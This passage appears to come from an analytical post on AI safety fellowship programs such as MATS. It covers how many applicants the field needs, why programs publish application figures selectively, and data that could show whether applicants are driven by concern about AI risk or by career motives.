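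The best number of applicants for the field depends on how much talent varies. If the best candidates are only somewhat better than the rest, each extra applicant soon adds almost nothing, while every failed attempt still costs donations. If a few are enormously better, a wide search is worthwhile, though too many people may still apply. In one version of the model, the field does best with about 11,600 applicants, but people still have reason to apply until there are more than 178,000. One more application costs a person about $690, while the field gains from another applicant only if that applicant adds at least $18,000 a year in impact.

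The post presents these numbers as a rough calculation based on assumptions about an imaginary engineer. Its point about incentives doesn't depend on them. Organizations that encourage people to apply don't bear the burden of failed attempts, and a large number of applications makes them look successful, so they have reason to seek more applications whether or not the extra applicants help.

Encouragement differs from the career motives above because Alice does care about AI risk. If advisers persuade more people like her to try, applications rise without any change in how worried people are. If advisers published the real odds and half of these people decided to donate instead, applications would fall, even though everyone was still as concerned.

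### Which programs publish their figures

Nearly all the application figures come from the programs themselves, often while they were raising money or looking for applicants. Kidd put annual growth at 1.8 times in his November post and at 1.4 to 1.7 times in the podcast interview shortly afterwards, depending on how one counts. Transformer reported that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold over three years. That is about right, but it is measured from summer 2022, when about 94 people applied. Applications have risen less than fivefold since summer 2023.

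Programs have little reason to announce a fall in applications. If ten programs had 1,000 applicants each, and five then grew to 1,500 while the other five shrank to 500, the total would stay the same. But if only the growing programs published their numbers, readers would see growth of 50 percent.

Some of the evidence is less open to this suspicion. AI Safety Camp published three years of flat applications while it was appealing for donations, and Kairos volunteered that SPAR's applications seemed to be getting worse. The MATS analysis, which reads like an internal document, includes winter rounds that drew fewer people than the previous summer's rounds.

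Applications to the programs that don't publish their numbers are also unlikely to have fallen by enough to cancel the growth since 2023. Several of these programs, including the fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI, didn't exist in 2023, so their applications can't be lower now than they were then. A more recent fall could more easily go unnoticed. If applications to Horizon or IAPS dropped by a third in 2026, the public record wouldn't show it. Funders could fix this by requiring every program they support to report how many applications it receives each year, whether the number rises or falls.

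### Data that would separate concern from career motives

Some of the necessary data already exist. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that mentors rate fellows on research skill, knowledge of AI safety and how well they share the program's mission. But it also found that the ratings are so closely correlated that a single overall score accounts for 60 to 70 percent of the variation. A mentor who likes a fellow's experiments probably rates their commitment highly too.

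Programs can easily ask applicants about their motives, but applicants know which answer the program wants and can get it from a chatbot. An experiment with advertisements would be harder to manipulate. A program could show one randomly chosen group an advertisement about the risks from AI and another group one about careers in AI research, then compare how many people in each group finish an application. Repeating this every year would show whether the advertisement about risks was becoming less effective.

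Choices that require people to give something up would be even better evidence. Some fellows receive offers from both a safety nonprofit and a company team that works on making AI more capable, and the company often pays much more. The share who accept the nonprofit's offer, recorded the same way each year, would be a better measure of concern than the number of applicants, provided the pay gap stayed about the same.

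Rejected applicants are the largest untapped source of evidence. MATS has received about 8,000 applications since 2022 and turned down most of them. It could trace a random sample of rejected applicants from each round, as BlueDot did with its 2022 participants. Those who only wanted a job in AI would probably take one elsewhere, while those worried about AI would be more likely to apply again, volunteer or do unpaid safety research. If a smaller share of the 2026 group than of the 2023 group were still pursuing safety work two years after rejection, the newer applicants probably cared less about it, although a tougher job market could also have discouraged them.
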